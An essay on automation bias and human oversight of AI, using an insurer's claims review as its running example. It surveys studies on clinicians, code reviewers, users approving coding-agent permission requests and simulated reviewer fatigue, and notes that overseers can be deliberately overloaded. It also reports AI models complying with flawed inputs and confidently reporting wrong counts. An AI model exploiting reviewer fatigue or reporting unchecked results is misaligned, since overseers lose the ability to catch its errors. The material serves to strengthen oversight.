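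Clinicians working alone were about 73% accurate. The accurate model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. With effects of that size, a hospital that couldn't tell which model it had would gain accuracy on average only if the chance of having the biased one were below about 20%. Good advice can help much more than this, though. Stein cites a trial on chest pain in which help from GPT-4 raised accuracy from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for another.

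The researchers also tested whether explanations would expose the bias. For half the clinicians, the system added a heat map showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. Some maps highlighted signs of low bone density, which are common in old age but irrelevant to pneumonia. With explanations, the accurate model raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 points and the biased model lowered it by 9.1. That drop was 2.3 points smaller than without explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a slight worsening to an improvement of about 7 points, which would still not have offset all the harm from the biased model.

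According to Jabbour, a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model. A heat map that highlights bones, for example, helps only a clinician who asks why a lung diagnosis should depend on them. Explanations add little even when the AI is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy in reading brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant.

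Designers might withhold doubtful predictions so that people don't follow wrong advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians, again on acute respiratory failure. The system hid predictions that might do harm, and clinicians were told that it had abstained and that they should decide for themselves. This reduced the overall damage from wrong advice, but clinicians left more conditions untreated. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, although they knew the system had withheld it. The experiment also assumed a way to identify harmful predictions, which is the hardest part of the problem in practice.

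Training in AI literacy does not reliably protect people from an AI's errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. Physicians whose version of GPT-4o contained deliberate, clinically significant errors reasoned significantly worse than those who received error-free suggestions. The effect therefore occurs even when people are free to decide whether to ask the AI for advice. Since all the participants had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it made them less vulnerable than untrained physicians.

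Physicians may keep believing a wrong AI even when they can see how patients fare. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports two experiments in which an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. The treatment worked equally well for everyone in one experiment and for nobody in the other. Physicians could see which patients recovered, but they still gave the treatment more often to the patients the AI had classified as sensitive and rated it as more effective for them. Treating those patients more often may have strengthened the belief, since the physicians would then have seen more of them recover after treatment, whatever the cause. A claims reviewer could make a similar mistake about a garage that the model labels high-risk, because she will find more faults in its invoices if she checks them more closely.

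### Reviewing code

AI tools now act as extra reviewers of code changes, and their comments direct the human reviewer's attention. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of comments from a large language model. They found more minor problems than developers without the comments, but they did not find more of the serious ones, save time or feel more confident.

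In *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) take such results as a sign that automated comments can draw attention towards easier problems. This resembles an error of omission, because developers look less closely at code the tool has not flagged. But the developers found no fewer serious defects than before, so the study is evidence that their attention shifted, not that they missed more. It does undermine the hope that AI comments on minor problems will free people to find serious ones.

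*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* also describes an industrial study of 4,335 proposed changes, in which developers acted on many of the automated comments but reported that others were faulty, unnecessary or irrelevant. The changes took longer on average to close. Bad comments take time to review even when people recognise them as bad, and an insurer should count that time when it adds an AI reviewer to help the human one.

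Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports a related result from his own experiments outside medicine: over time, people came to rely more on AI assistance that gave direct answers than on assistance that supported their own deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. The paper is a policy article and gives no effect sizes, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for how much it matters. If the finding holds for claims, a summary that ends in "pay" or "refuse" is riskier than one that sets out the policy terms and the facts for the reviewer to compare.

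### What expertise and accountability change

Reviewers catch AI errors. The students in the circuit-board experiment found about two-thirds of the defects that the robot had missed, and the physicians in the heart-sound study rejected more than half of the wrong recommendations in the last block. A reviewer with those rates reduces the total number of errors, provided that she introduces fewer than she removes. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for success: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Their participants met the first standard only in the three blocks after the AI became unreliable, and in those blocks they fell short of the second.

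Experts are generally less prone to automation bias than novices. The reviews that Stein cites found that expertise reduces both kinds of error but does not eliminate them. One reason may be that experts use advice differently. Columbia University describes physicians who used an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople and less experienced clinicians were more likely to adopt the explanation as their own. Experts can compare the AI's answer with one they reached independently, though the heart-sound study shows that people can still abandon their own answer.

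Reviewers who resist AI advice may not be good at judging it. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists checked heart ultrasound scans for severe narrowing of a valve, with and without an AI. One experienced cardiologist, who resisted the AI's advice, had low accuracy without it and did not improve with it. The other four improved on average, and their detection of severe cases rose by 5.5 percentage points from 77.8%. The comparison is tentative because the researchers separated the resistant reader only after seeing the results. Still, an insurer that measured only how often its reviewers overruled the model might mistake an inaccurate reviewer for a careful one.

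In experiments that Stein cites, people who felt strongly that they were personally accountable for their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Merely complying with procedures did not give the same protection. A box labelled "I have checked this claim" may therefore achieve little if the reviewer believes that the model or a colleague is responsible. Teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that the automation had failed to flag. This fits *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, in which a second person helped only when both people expected individual feedback.

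### The Patriot incidents of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US crews operating the Patriot air-defence missile system fired on two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, in separate incidents that killed three people. In both cases the crews made errors of commission, in the terms used above, because, as Stein recounts, they acted on the system's automated classification of the aircraft as a threat.

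A later analysis named unwarranted trust in these classifications as a primary contributing factor. The crews were well trained in operating the system, but their training had not sufficiently emphasised verifying threats independently, and their working conditions made verification difficult. Although someone was present to make the decision in each incident, the crew had little practical means of reaching a different one. The analysis traced the problem to the system's development, the training and the organisation's culture, not to the crews alone.

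Two accidents can't show how often crews accepted wrong classifications or correctly overruled them. The accidents also differ from most office work, where reviewers have more time to decide and can often reverse a mistake. But they answer the objection that people in the experiments would have checked more carefully if lives had depended on it. Lives depended on these crews' decisions, and the crews still relied on the machine, as they had been trained to do.

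Warning the crews that a classification might be wrong would probably not have been enough. Stein reports that, in research on pilots, training that exposes people to deliberate automation failures reduces automation bias more than training that only warns them failures are possible. Even pilots trained this way remain somewhat prone to the bias.

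## How a reviewer declines over a shift and over months

Each participant in the heart-sound study judged 40 recordings. A claims reviewer with 29 seconds per claim reviews that many in about twenty minutes, and continues all day, throughout the year.

Three processes can raise a reviewer's miss rate over a shift and over the following months and years. During a shift, her attention falls as she watches for errors that seldom appear. Over hours to months, she gets used to approving because nearly every approval is harmless. Psychologists call this weakening response to a repeated signal *habituation*. Over months and years, she may also suffer *skill loss*, the decline of an ability she no longer practises because a machine does the task. Rest can restore her attention, but a day off won't reverse habituation or skill loss.

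### Attention over a shift

Psychologists call the fall in accuracy during long monitoring the *vigilance decrement*. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite evidence of such declines in prolonged or repetitive work, including radiology. One example is a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when a typical day's work was 50. A single misdiagnosis can't show how quickly accuracy falls. Reading that many cases also leaves less time for each, so haste as well as tiredness may explain the mistake.

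For their simulations, Zhang and colleagues assume that a person first warms up and then tires. Accuracy rises to a peak, *w*<sub>peak</sub>, and then falls towards a base level, *w*<sub>base</sub>. After the peak, it is

*w*<sub>base</sub> + (*w*<sub>peak</sub> − *w*<sub>base</sub>) / (1 + e<sup>*k*(*n* − *m*)</sup>),

where *n* is the number of cases the person has judged, *m* is the number at which accuracy is halfway between peak and base, and *k* sets how steep the fall is. In one of their examples, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. In a session of 100 cases, this person would peak after 5 cases, then drop to about 96% after 20, 85% after 38 and 73% after 60.

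The order of the queue matters on a curve like this, because if the insurer sorted its claims by amount and left the largest until last, the reviewer would reach the most expensive errors when she was least likely to notice them. But the numbers are settings for a simulation, not measurements. Zhang and colleagues took the general shape from research on mental fatigue and assumed that people recover overnight but not during a session, so the curve can't show how much a break would help.

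### The time available for each item

*Review load* is the number and difficulty of items a reviewer must judge in a given time, and a manager can calculate part of it before anyone starts work. Suppose the insurer now employs five reviewers, who each spend seven hours a day on claims. Together they have 5 × 7 × 3,600 = 126,000 seconds a day, or 126 seconds per claim if there are 1,000 claims. If the model's speed lets the insurer accept 10,000 claims a day, they have 12.6 seconds per claim, and each reviewer must judge 2,000 claims a day instead of 200. The insurer would need 50 reviewers to get back to 126 seconds.

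If a proper check takes 25 seconds, the five reviewers can complete 5,040 a day. Suppose they miss 10% of the errors in the claims they check, and approve the other 4,960 claims without reading them. Their overall miss rate is then 0.504 × 0.10 + 0.496 × 1, or about 55%, even if they never get tired.

According to Reid and colleagues, systems of several agents can fail when oversight saturates before people can intervene. The reviewers in this example saturate at about 5,000 claims a day, but this isn't visible because they can always clear the queue by clicking faster.

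### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses at least six times between June 1985 and January 1987. It also stopped often for harmless reasons. After a minor fault, the machine paused, and the operator could resume treatment by pressing "P" for "proceed". It required a full reset only after five such restarts. Some error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual did not explain the numbers.

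According to *The Operator Interface*, a supplement to an article on the accidents, a therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. At that rate, an operator would see 1,000 in five working weeks. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions. She had also learned in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

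*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes an accident at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986. An experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, noticed the mistake, corrected it and started the treatment. The machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units she had requested. She pressed "P", as she normally did after a pause.

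The patient had in fact received a massive overdose and was getting up to find help when the operator restarted the beam. She could neither see nor hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with the 180 his doctors had prescribed. He died five months later.

Pressing "P" was reasonable given what the operator knew. The screen indicated too small a dose, and earlier pauses had only caused delays. Habituation explains why she restarted the machine without checking on the patient, but it can't explain the first overdose, which came before any message appeared. Three weeks later, the same operator made and corrected the same typing mistake with another patient. This time the intercom was working, and when she heard him moaning she ran to help him instead of pressing "P", but he died,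 as did the first patient.

The underlying software fault could make the machine miss a correction if the operator typed it quickly, leaving some parts set for one kind of beam and some for the other. The operator had become fast enough through practice to trigger the fault. Leveson and Turner attribute the overdoses mainly to software errors and the manufacturer's development practices, although operators sometimes made mistakes too. An older model, the Therac-20, had the same software fault, but separate hardware circuits stopped the beam, so it only blew fuses.

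The machine also had a check that relied on entering data twice. Operators set some values by hand in the treatment room and typed them again at the console, and the software compared the two. When operators complained that this took too long, the manufacturer let them copy the treatment site data by pressing the return key. The software could then be comparing those values with a copy of themselves.

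### Approving an agent's requests

Users of coding agents also see a stream of requests that are nearly all harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the agent's permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. The two figures may cover different users and requests, so the rise does not prove that users became less careful.

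A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention. If one request in a hundred deserves refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. In Anthropic's comparison, users reject 3% of permission requests and 39% of the plans an agent proposes. The difference suggests that people examine plans more closely, but they may also reject a harmless plan because they prefer a different approach.

A better test is to give people a request they should refuse. A research company hired by Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, without running the command. The testers refused 13.6% of these requests. They refused about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked at the same rate however long the session was.

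Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures for early and late requests come from different people. Testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Still, they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session, so most of the problem existed before the session's requests could have tired them. They may have brought the habit of approving from their ordinary work.

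Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, cites research in which people paid less attention to warnings the more often they saw them.

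Paying attention helps only if the request contains the information the reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request gave the user too little information for a sound decision, and some reports fell into both groups. A request to run a script named "setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any code, so even a fully alert user who sees only its name can't judge it. The study covers only reported problems, so it can't show how often careless approval does no harm.

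Habituation may also build up over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Over seven months and 11,429 reviews, their approval rate for these changes rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Their approval rate for changes written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

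Yu considers habituation under a growing workload the most likely explanation. But the agents may have started to write better code, in which case reviewers were right to approve more and comment less. Yu controlled for calendar time and found that the typical change had not become smaller, but size is a poor measure of quality because a small change can contain a serious fault. Reviews also took much longer to arrive, which Yu attributes to time in a queue rather than closer reading. To decide between the explanations, a researcher would have to count the faults that reviewers approved early and late in the period.

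### A model of the reviewer's capacity

If every request makes the next check less reliable, a system that asks less often may be safer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this idea with a simulated coding agent. A scoring system rates the risk of each action the agent proposes from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a reviewer. At her *n*th review, the chance that she catches a dangerous action is

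*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)),

where *C* is her capacity. Her reliability is 1 up to *C* reviews, then falls by 0.02 with each further review until it reaches 0.2. With *C* = 25, it is 0.6 at the 45th review and reaches the floor at the 65th.

Turan varied the threshold and calculated how many dangerous actions got through, either because they ran automatically or because the reviewer missed them:

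| Capacity *C* | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the safest threshold | Dangerous actions that get through at that threshold | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The test set contained 125 actions, 83 of them dangerous. With *C* = 25, about 35 dangerous actions get through at the safest threshold, compared with about 47 if the reviewer sees everything.

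Reviewing everything does worse because each extra review makes later ones less reliable. Suppose *C* is 25 and an extra action joins the front of a queue of more than 65. It moves 40 later actions one place down the sloping part of the curve, which lowers the chance of catching each one, if dangerous, by 0.02. If a share *p* of those 40 actions is dangerous, the reviewer catches an average of 40 × 0.02 × *p* = 0.8*p* fewer dangerous actions. If the extra action has a probability *q* of being dangerous, reviewing it adds an average of *q* catches, because she is still fresh. Sending it to her is therefore worthwhile only if *q* is greater than 0.8*p*.

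So asking her to review clearly safe actions lets more dangerous ones through. But if the risk scores were no better than chance, *q* would equal *p*, and every extra review would help on average, because even a tired reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, while none are caught if they run automatically. The benefit of asking less often therefore depends on both fatigue and how well the system sorts actions by risk.

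The results come from a simulation with an assumed fatigue curve and no human reviewers. One author labelled the 125 actions, most of which were deliberately difficult. When Turan had a language model label the same actions in three roles, including a cautious reviewer and a pragmatic one, agreement among the roles was only 0.52 on a version of kappa for several raters. The order of the actions also affects the result. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the queue, about 52% would get through under the formula when the reviewer sees every action, so the reported 57% suggests that more of them came late.

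Turan claims only the general pattern, not the exact percentages. The model doesn't include breaks, and its numbers would be unrealistic for a claims office. In the model, a reviewer with *C* = 25 and 1,000 claims a day would make more than 900 of her decisions at the lowest reliability and miss about 76% of the errors. Someone could also overload a reviewer on purpose, which is another reason to send her fewer routine items.

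When Turan published the model in June 2026, he knew of no fatigue curve based on real people reviewing agents' actions. Anthropic's experiment, published two months later, provides two rough points on such a curve, which support the direction of the model's decline but not its starting level. The fresh testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands, a lower rate than that of the fully exhausted reviewer in Turan's model. If real reviewers start that low, sending them fewer requests will help much less than the model predicts, unless the lighter load also changes how they read each request.

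Turan took the idea of a reviewer who tires from FALCON, Zhang and colleagues' system. FALCON belongs to a field called *learning to defer*, in which a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. Most such systems assume that the person's error rate never changes. FALCON counts how many cases the person has judged and uses that count, along with the new case, to choose who decides. It might give a hard case to an expert in the morning but leave an equally hard one to the AI in the afternoon.

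Zhang and colleagues report that FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods on four image datasets when each method sent the same share of cases to experts. It also worked with fatigue patterns that were not in its training data. But the experts were simulated with the kind of curve described above, so the tests don't show how well FALCON would work with real fatigue.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) presents DeCCaF, a related system that divides cases among several experts, each with a limited workload, and treats some mistakes as worse than others. It was tested on a million synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent. Turan points out that DeCCaF limits how many cases an expert receives but treats the expert's error rate as fixed. An insurer with five reviewers could use a system like DeCCaF to assign claims, but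 would need something like FALCON to account for the reviewers' fatigue.

### Bainbridge's argument about skill

A reviewer may be well rested and read every claim carefully, yet no longer know how to judge it. This concern underlies Bainbridge's irony of automation. Designers automate the work a machine can do and leave the rest to people. The remaining cases are often rare and difficult, and the routine work that was automated used to prepare people for them by keeping their skills in practice and keeping them informed about what was going on.

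Even a conscientious claims reviewer will forget how to calculate the value of a damaged roof if the model always does it for her. Mitchell and colleagues extend the concern to people who learn a job with AI from the start and may never develop the basic skills they would need to step in. They also warn that experts can rely too heavily on AI in areas just outside their expertise, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language.

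### Colonoscopy without AI

Researchers can test for skill loss by taking the AI away and seeing how well people work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a study of doctors who use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen. As part of a larger trial, the clinics used the tool on some dates and not on others.

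The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists performed both sets, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

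Because the study was observational, other changes between the two periods could explain the drop. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. These counts include examinations with AI but leave out the first 100 at each clinic after the tool arrived. Busier endoscopists may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. The clinic with the highest detection rate at the start, 39.7%, also had the largest drop, 12.1 percentage points. Part of that drop may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge all these problems.

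Earlier trials had found that AI increased detection by about 8 percentage points, but the Polish endoscopists found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients when they used it, fewer than they had found without it before it arrived. This raises a further doubt, because more hurried work, or patients with fewer adenomas, would have lowered the results both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison groups, who worked without it, had already grown used to having it. Comparing these clinics with others that became just as busy but had no AI would help to decide which explanation is right.

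Even if AI caused the drop, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. They had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over so long. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. That would be a change in effort, which might be easier to reverse. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination also hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), although these were too rare for a precise comparison.

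### A randomised trial of unaided work

In April 2026, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reported three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 participants. Some participants solved a series of problems with help from GPT-5, which already had the answers, and others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems:

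| Experiment | Problems solved alone: AI group / control group | Problems skipped: AI group / control group |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The effect measured in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before providing the AI, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. That gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipped problems was not.

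How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, participants who said they mainly asked it for answers went on to solve 65% of the problems on their own. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about doing well.

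The experiments are good evidence that AI help can reduce performance soon after it ends, but weaker evidence of skill loss over months. Participants used the AI for only 10 to 15 minutes, and the researchers tested them immediately afterwards. The control group had also just practised on similar problems, while many in the AI group had copied the answers, so the AI group may have done worse because they had missed practice and were less willing to try, rather than because they had lost skills. Participants also received the same payment whether they solved a problem or skipped it, while a claims reviewer has more reason to persist.

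### Practice, rotation and apprenticeships

Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the colonoscopy study, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". The obvious remedy is regular practice without AI. If each of the insurer's five reviewers spent half an hour a day assessing claims from the original documents, the time available to review each of the day's 1,000 claims would fall from 126 to 117 seconds. At ten minutes per practice claim, each reviewer would assess about 60 claims a month without AI. Reviewers would also need to learn which of their answers were wrong, because practice without feedback can reinforce mistakes.

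The colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt that practice is enough. After the endoscopists began using AI, they still performed 47% of the examinations in the study without it, yet their detection rate without AI fell. That is far more unaided work than most employers would schedule. If the rate fell because of lower effort, more unaided work might not help unless people took it as seriously as the rest of their job. The fall could also have come from the heavier caseload, in which case the study isn't evidence for or against practice.

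Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate staff to protect their attention, train them to recognise fatigue and preserve their professional skills. How often staff need to rotate depends on the load. If Turan's capacity of 25 reviews were right and a change of task fully restored attention, a reviewer with 126 seconds per claim could work for about 53 minutes before switching, which is practical. With 12.6 seconds per claim, she would need to switch after about 5 minutes, which is too soon to be practical, so rotation can't make up for having too few reviewers.

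The task she switches to also matters. Moving from one approval queue to another may do little to restore her attention or break her habit of approving. Assessing a claim from the documents gives her a change and some practice. Rotation also has a drawback, because someone who sees the same kind of claim every day is more likely to notice when a garage starts padding its invoices.

Practice and rotation can help only people who already have the skill. To train new reviewers, the insurer would have to rebuild the apprenticeship that routine claims used to provide. A trainee could assess claims from the documents without the model, compare her decisions with those of an experienced colleague, and start reviewing the model's work only when her decisions were good enough. If she used AI while learning, it could give hints instead of answers. Liu and colleagues cite a study of secondary school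 students in which practising with GPT-4 reduced their later performance without it, while a version designed as a tutor did less damage. They doubt such measures will be enough on their own, because ordinary AI assistants still make it easy to get the answer.

Apprenticeships also take some of the staff time that the insurer hoped to save with AI, while the benefit comes years later. The current reviewers learned to assess claims before the model arrived, so the insurer could stop training people now and notice no difference until those reviewers leave.

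## Designing the pipeline so that a human error does not spread

Rest, practice and training can slow a reviewer's decline, but she will still miss some errors, and the clerk will still make some. The damage depends on how far each error spreads. If the form rejects a wrong amount, the clerk loses a few seconds, but if that amount reaches a payment, an archive and a training set, it can cost the insurer money for years.

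### Stopping wrong entries at the form

A form can limit what the clerk can enter, for example by offering a menu of damage types instead of a text box. It can also check entries against rules, such as a rule that the damage must have happened before the claim arrived.

Numbers that the insurer issues can carry a check digit. To create a policy number of up to ten digits, the insurer multiplies the first digit by 1, the second by 2 and so on, then picks the last digit so that the products add up to a multiple of 11. It skips numbers for which no digit works. If the clerk gets one digit wrong, or swaps two different neighbouring digits, the sum is no longer a multiple of 11, and the form can reject the number immediately.

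Amounts have no such protection. If the clerk types 1,540 instead of 1,450, the result is still a plausible price for a car repair. The software could detect the swap if the clerk also typed every item on the invoice, because the items would not add up to the mistyped total, but that would require much more typing.

A common way to catch entry errors is to enter the data twice and compare the results. The meta-analysis *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* gives a pooled error rate of 0.29% of fields for data typed once and 0.14% for data typed twice. Where staff had to find the values in medical records, the rate was 6.57%. Rates differed widely between studies, so these averages are rough guides.

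The insurer's clerk reads whatever documents a claimant sends in, which is closer to picking values out of records than to plain typing. In this hypothetical example the clerk gets only 0.25% of fields wrong, but a real clerk may do much worse. Double entry also won't catch the error if the clerk takes the wrong figure from an invoice and types it twice, so someone has to check the entry against the document.

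Even when double entry works, it may not be worth the effort. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* examined four clinical trials of a drug against parasitic worms. Double entry reduced entry errors but had little effect on the estimated infection rates or on how the researchers classified the drug's efficacy. A few wrong entries matter little in an average over many patients. An insurer pays each claim separately, so it has more reason to double-check the amount claimed than a field it uses only for annual statistics.

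Validation can also do harm. If the form flags too many correct entries, the clerk may learn to click past the warnings. A compulsory field encourages the clerk to guess when the document doesn't contain the answer, so the form needs a "not stated" option.

### Getting the model to question its input

The AI model could also catch a bad entry, because it reads the whole record and may detect that 14,500 is too much for a cracked windscreen. However, language models often fail to object. *When helpfulness backfires* reports that they complied with illogical medical requests even when they had the knowledge to spot the flaw, and warns that simple input errors could produce false information in the same way. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, describes tests in which models often elaborated on false details in simulated patient cases. Prompts meant to prevent this only made it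 less common. *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026) therefore proposes a separate step that locates and clarifies factual errors in the input before the model answers.

Models that do object may do so too gently. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), which covers five languages, reports that they tend to phrase objections indirectly and mix them with agreement. A study with 300 people suggested that such replies may fail to correct a false belief. A reviewer could easily read "this appears to be a valid claim, although the amount may merit a second look" as advice to pay.

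A query is harder to overlook if it has its own field and stops the claim until somebody answers. Reid and colleagues recommend *structured handoffs*, in which one step passes data to the next in fixed fields instead of free text. In their invented example, a travel assistant asks a booking agent for a flight without naming the departure airport. When the request is free text, the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. An empty airport field in the request makes the agent stop and ask instead.

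The model also needs evidence that something is wrong, and it must be allowed not to answer. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested both with agents that had to report counts from data services. Some services returned a wrong count without an error message. With no safeguard, agents reported a wrong count in 74.0% of the runs with a fault. A checklist reduced this only to 72.3%, because the wrong count looked normal.

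An independent check provided evidence by sending extra queries, but when it only warned the agents, they still gave a wrong number in 70.1% of runs. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%. Accepting only counts that passed the check left between 0.5% and 24.8% wrong, depending on the model, because agents kept trying other queries until one passed. These faults came from software rather than clerks, but the same reasoning applies to an insurance claim. A model that sees only the clerk's record has nothing to compare it with, so the insurer should also give it the policy database and typical repair prices, and let it return a claim undecided.

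### Leaving fixed rules to software

Some errors can be detected without judgement. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a rule-based checker that examines commands before they run. On 9,930 commands that an AI agent might send to a computer, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Its checks of syntax and of whether the program existed caught half of all errors with no false alarms. Every false alarm came from checks of a command's options, which relied on incomplete help texts.

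An insurer could let its software block a claim when the rule is exact, such as the requirement that the policy be in force on the day of the damage. When the rule relies on an incomplete list, such as typical repair prices, the software should pass the claim to a person.

Althoubi also found that how an instruction identifies its target affects whether a mistake is visible. Edits that located a passage in a file by its content failed without corrupting the file when the content did not match. Edits that used line numbers corrupted 99.1% of files after a shift of one line. An instruction to pay "the claimant in row 212" of a spreadsheet carries the same risk if somebody inserts a row. If the instruction gives both the policy number and the surname, the payment will stop when the two don't match.

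Software can also check the model's text. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital system that rejects any generated report containing a number it cannot trace to an input field. According to the paper, this limits fabrication but not misinterpretation. In the claims pipeline, the filter would block an amount the model had made up but accept the clerk's wrong amount, because that amount is in the record.

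### Giving the reviewer evidence and something to do

Showing the reviewer the original documents prevents far more wrong payments than adding a colleague who reads the same summary, but documents take time to read. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested ways to reduce that time. Participants checked AI-generated answers using the full source document, passages a search tool retrieved from it, or an AI's explanation of whether the source supported the answer. They worked faster with the passages than with the full document, and about as well. They were also fast with the AI's explanation, but they relied on it too much and became less accurate.

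Links to sources are a weaker safeguard than the passages themselves. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises earlier research in which verifiable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. But *Show me the evidence* (2026) cites a study in which participants clicked on the sources only 22–28% of the time. The researchers had chosen reliable sources, so the names alone may have helped. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), citations affected how much physicians relied on an AI's advice even when the advice was wrong and no source could have supported it.

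A claims screen should show the relevant parts of the invoice and the policy, not just a link to them. It is safer to search for these passages using the facts of the claim instead of the model's conclusion, so that the search doesn't favour passages that agree with the model. The search can still miss the clause that matters, so the reviewer needs a quick way to open the whole document.

Swain and Guttmann rated a hands-on test far above a checklist. For example, a programmer can run the code instead of reading it. A claims reviewer can type the amount and date from the documents into empty boxes, and the software can compare them with the clerk's record.

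This requires her to open the documents, and it can reveal a misreading as well as a typing error. Her entry still counts if she later agrees with the model, unlike a first answer in the heart-sound study. The test fails if both people misread the same smudged digit, or if the software lets her copy the clerk's value, as the Therac-25 let operators copy treatment data with the return key.

### Dividing the work and making refusal possible

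If two people review a claim, each can check something different. One might compare the record with the documents while the other decides whether the policy covers the damage. Mitchell and colleagues add that a reviewer should not benefit from the approval, so a salesperson should not approve a claim from a customer she wants to keep.

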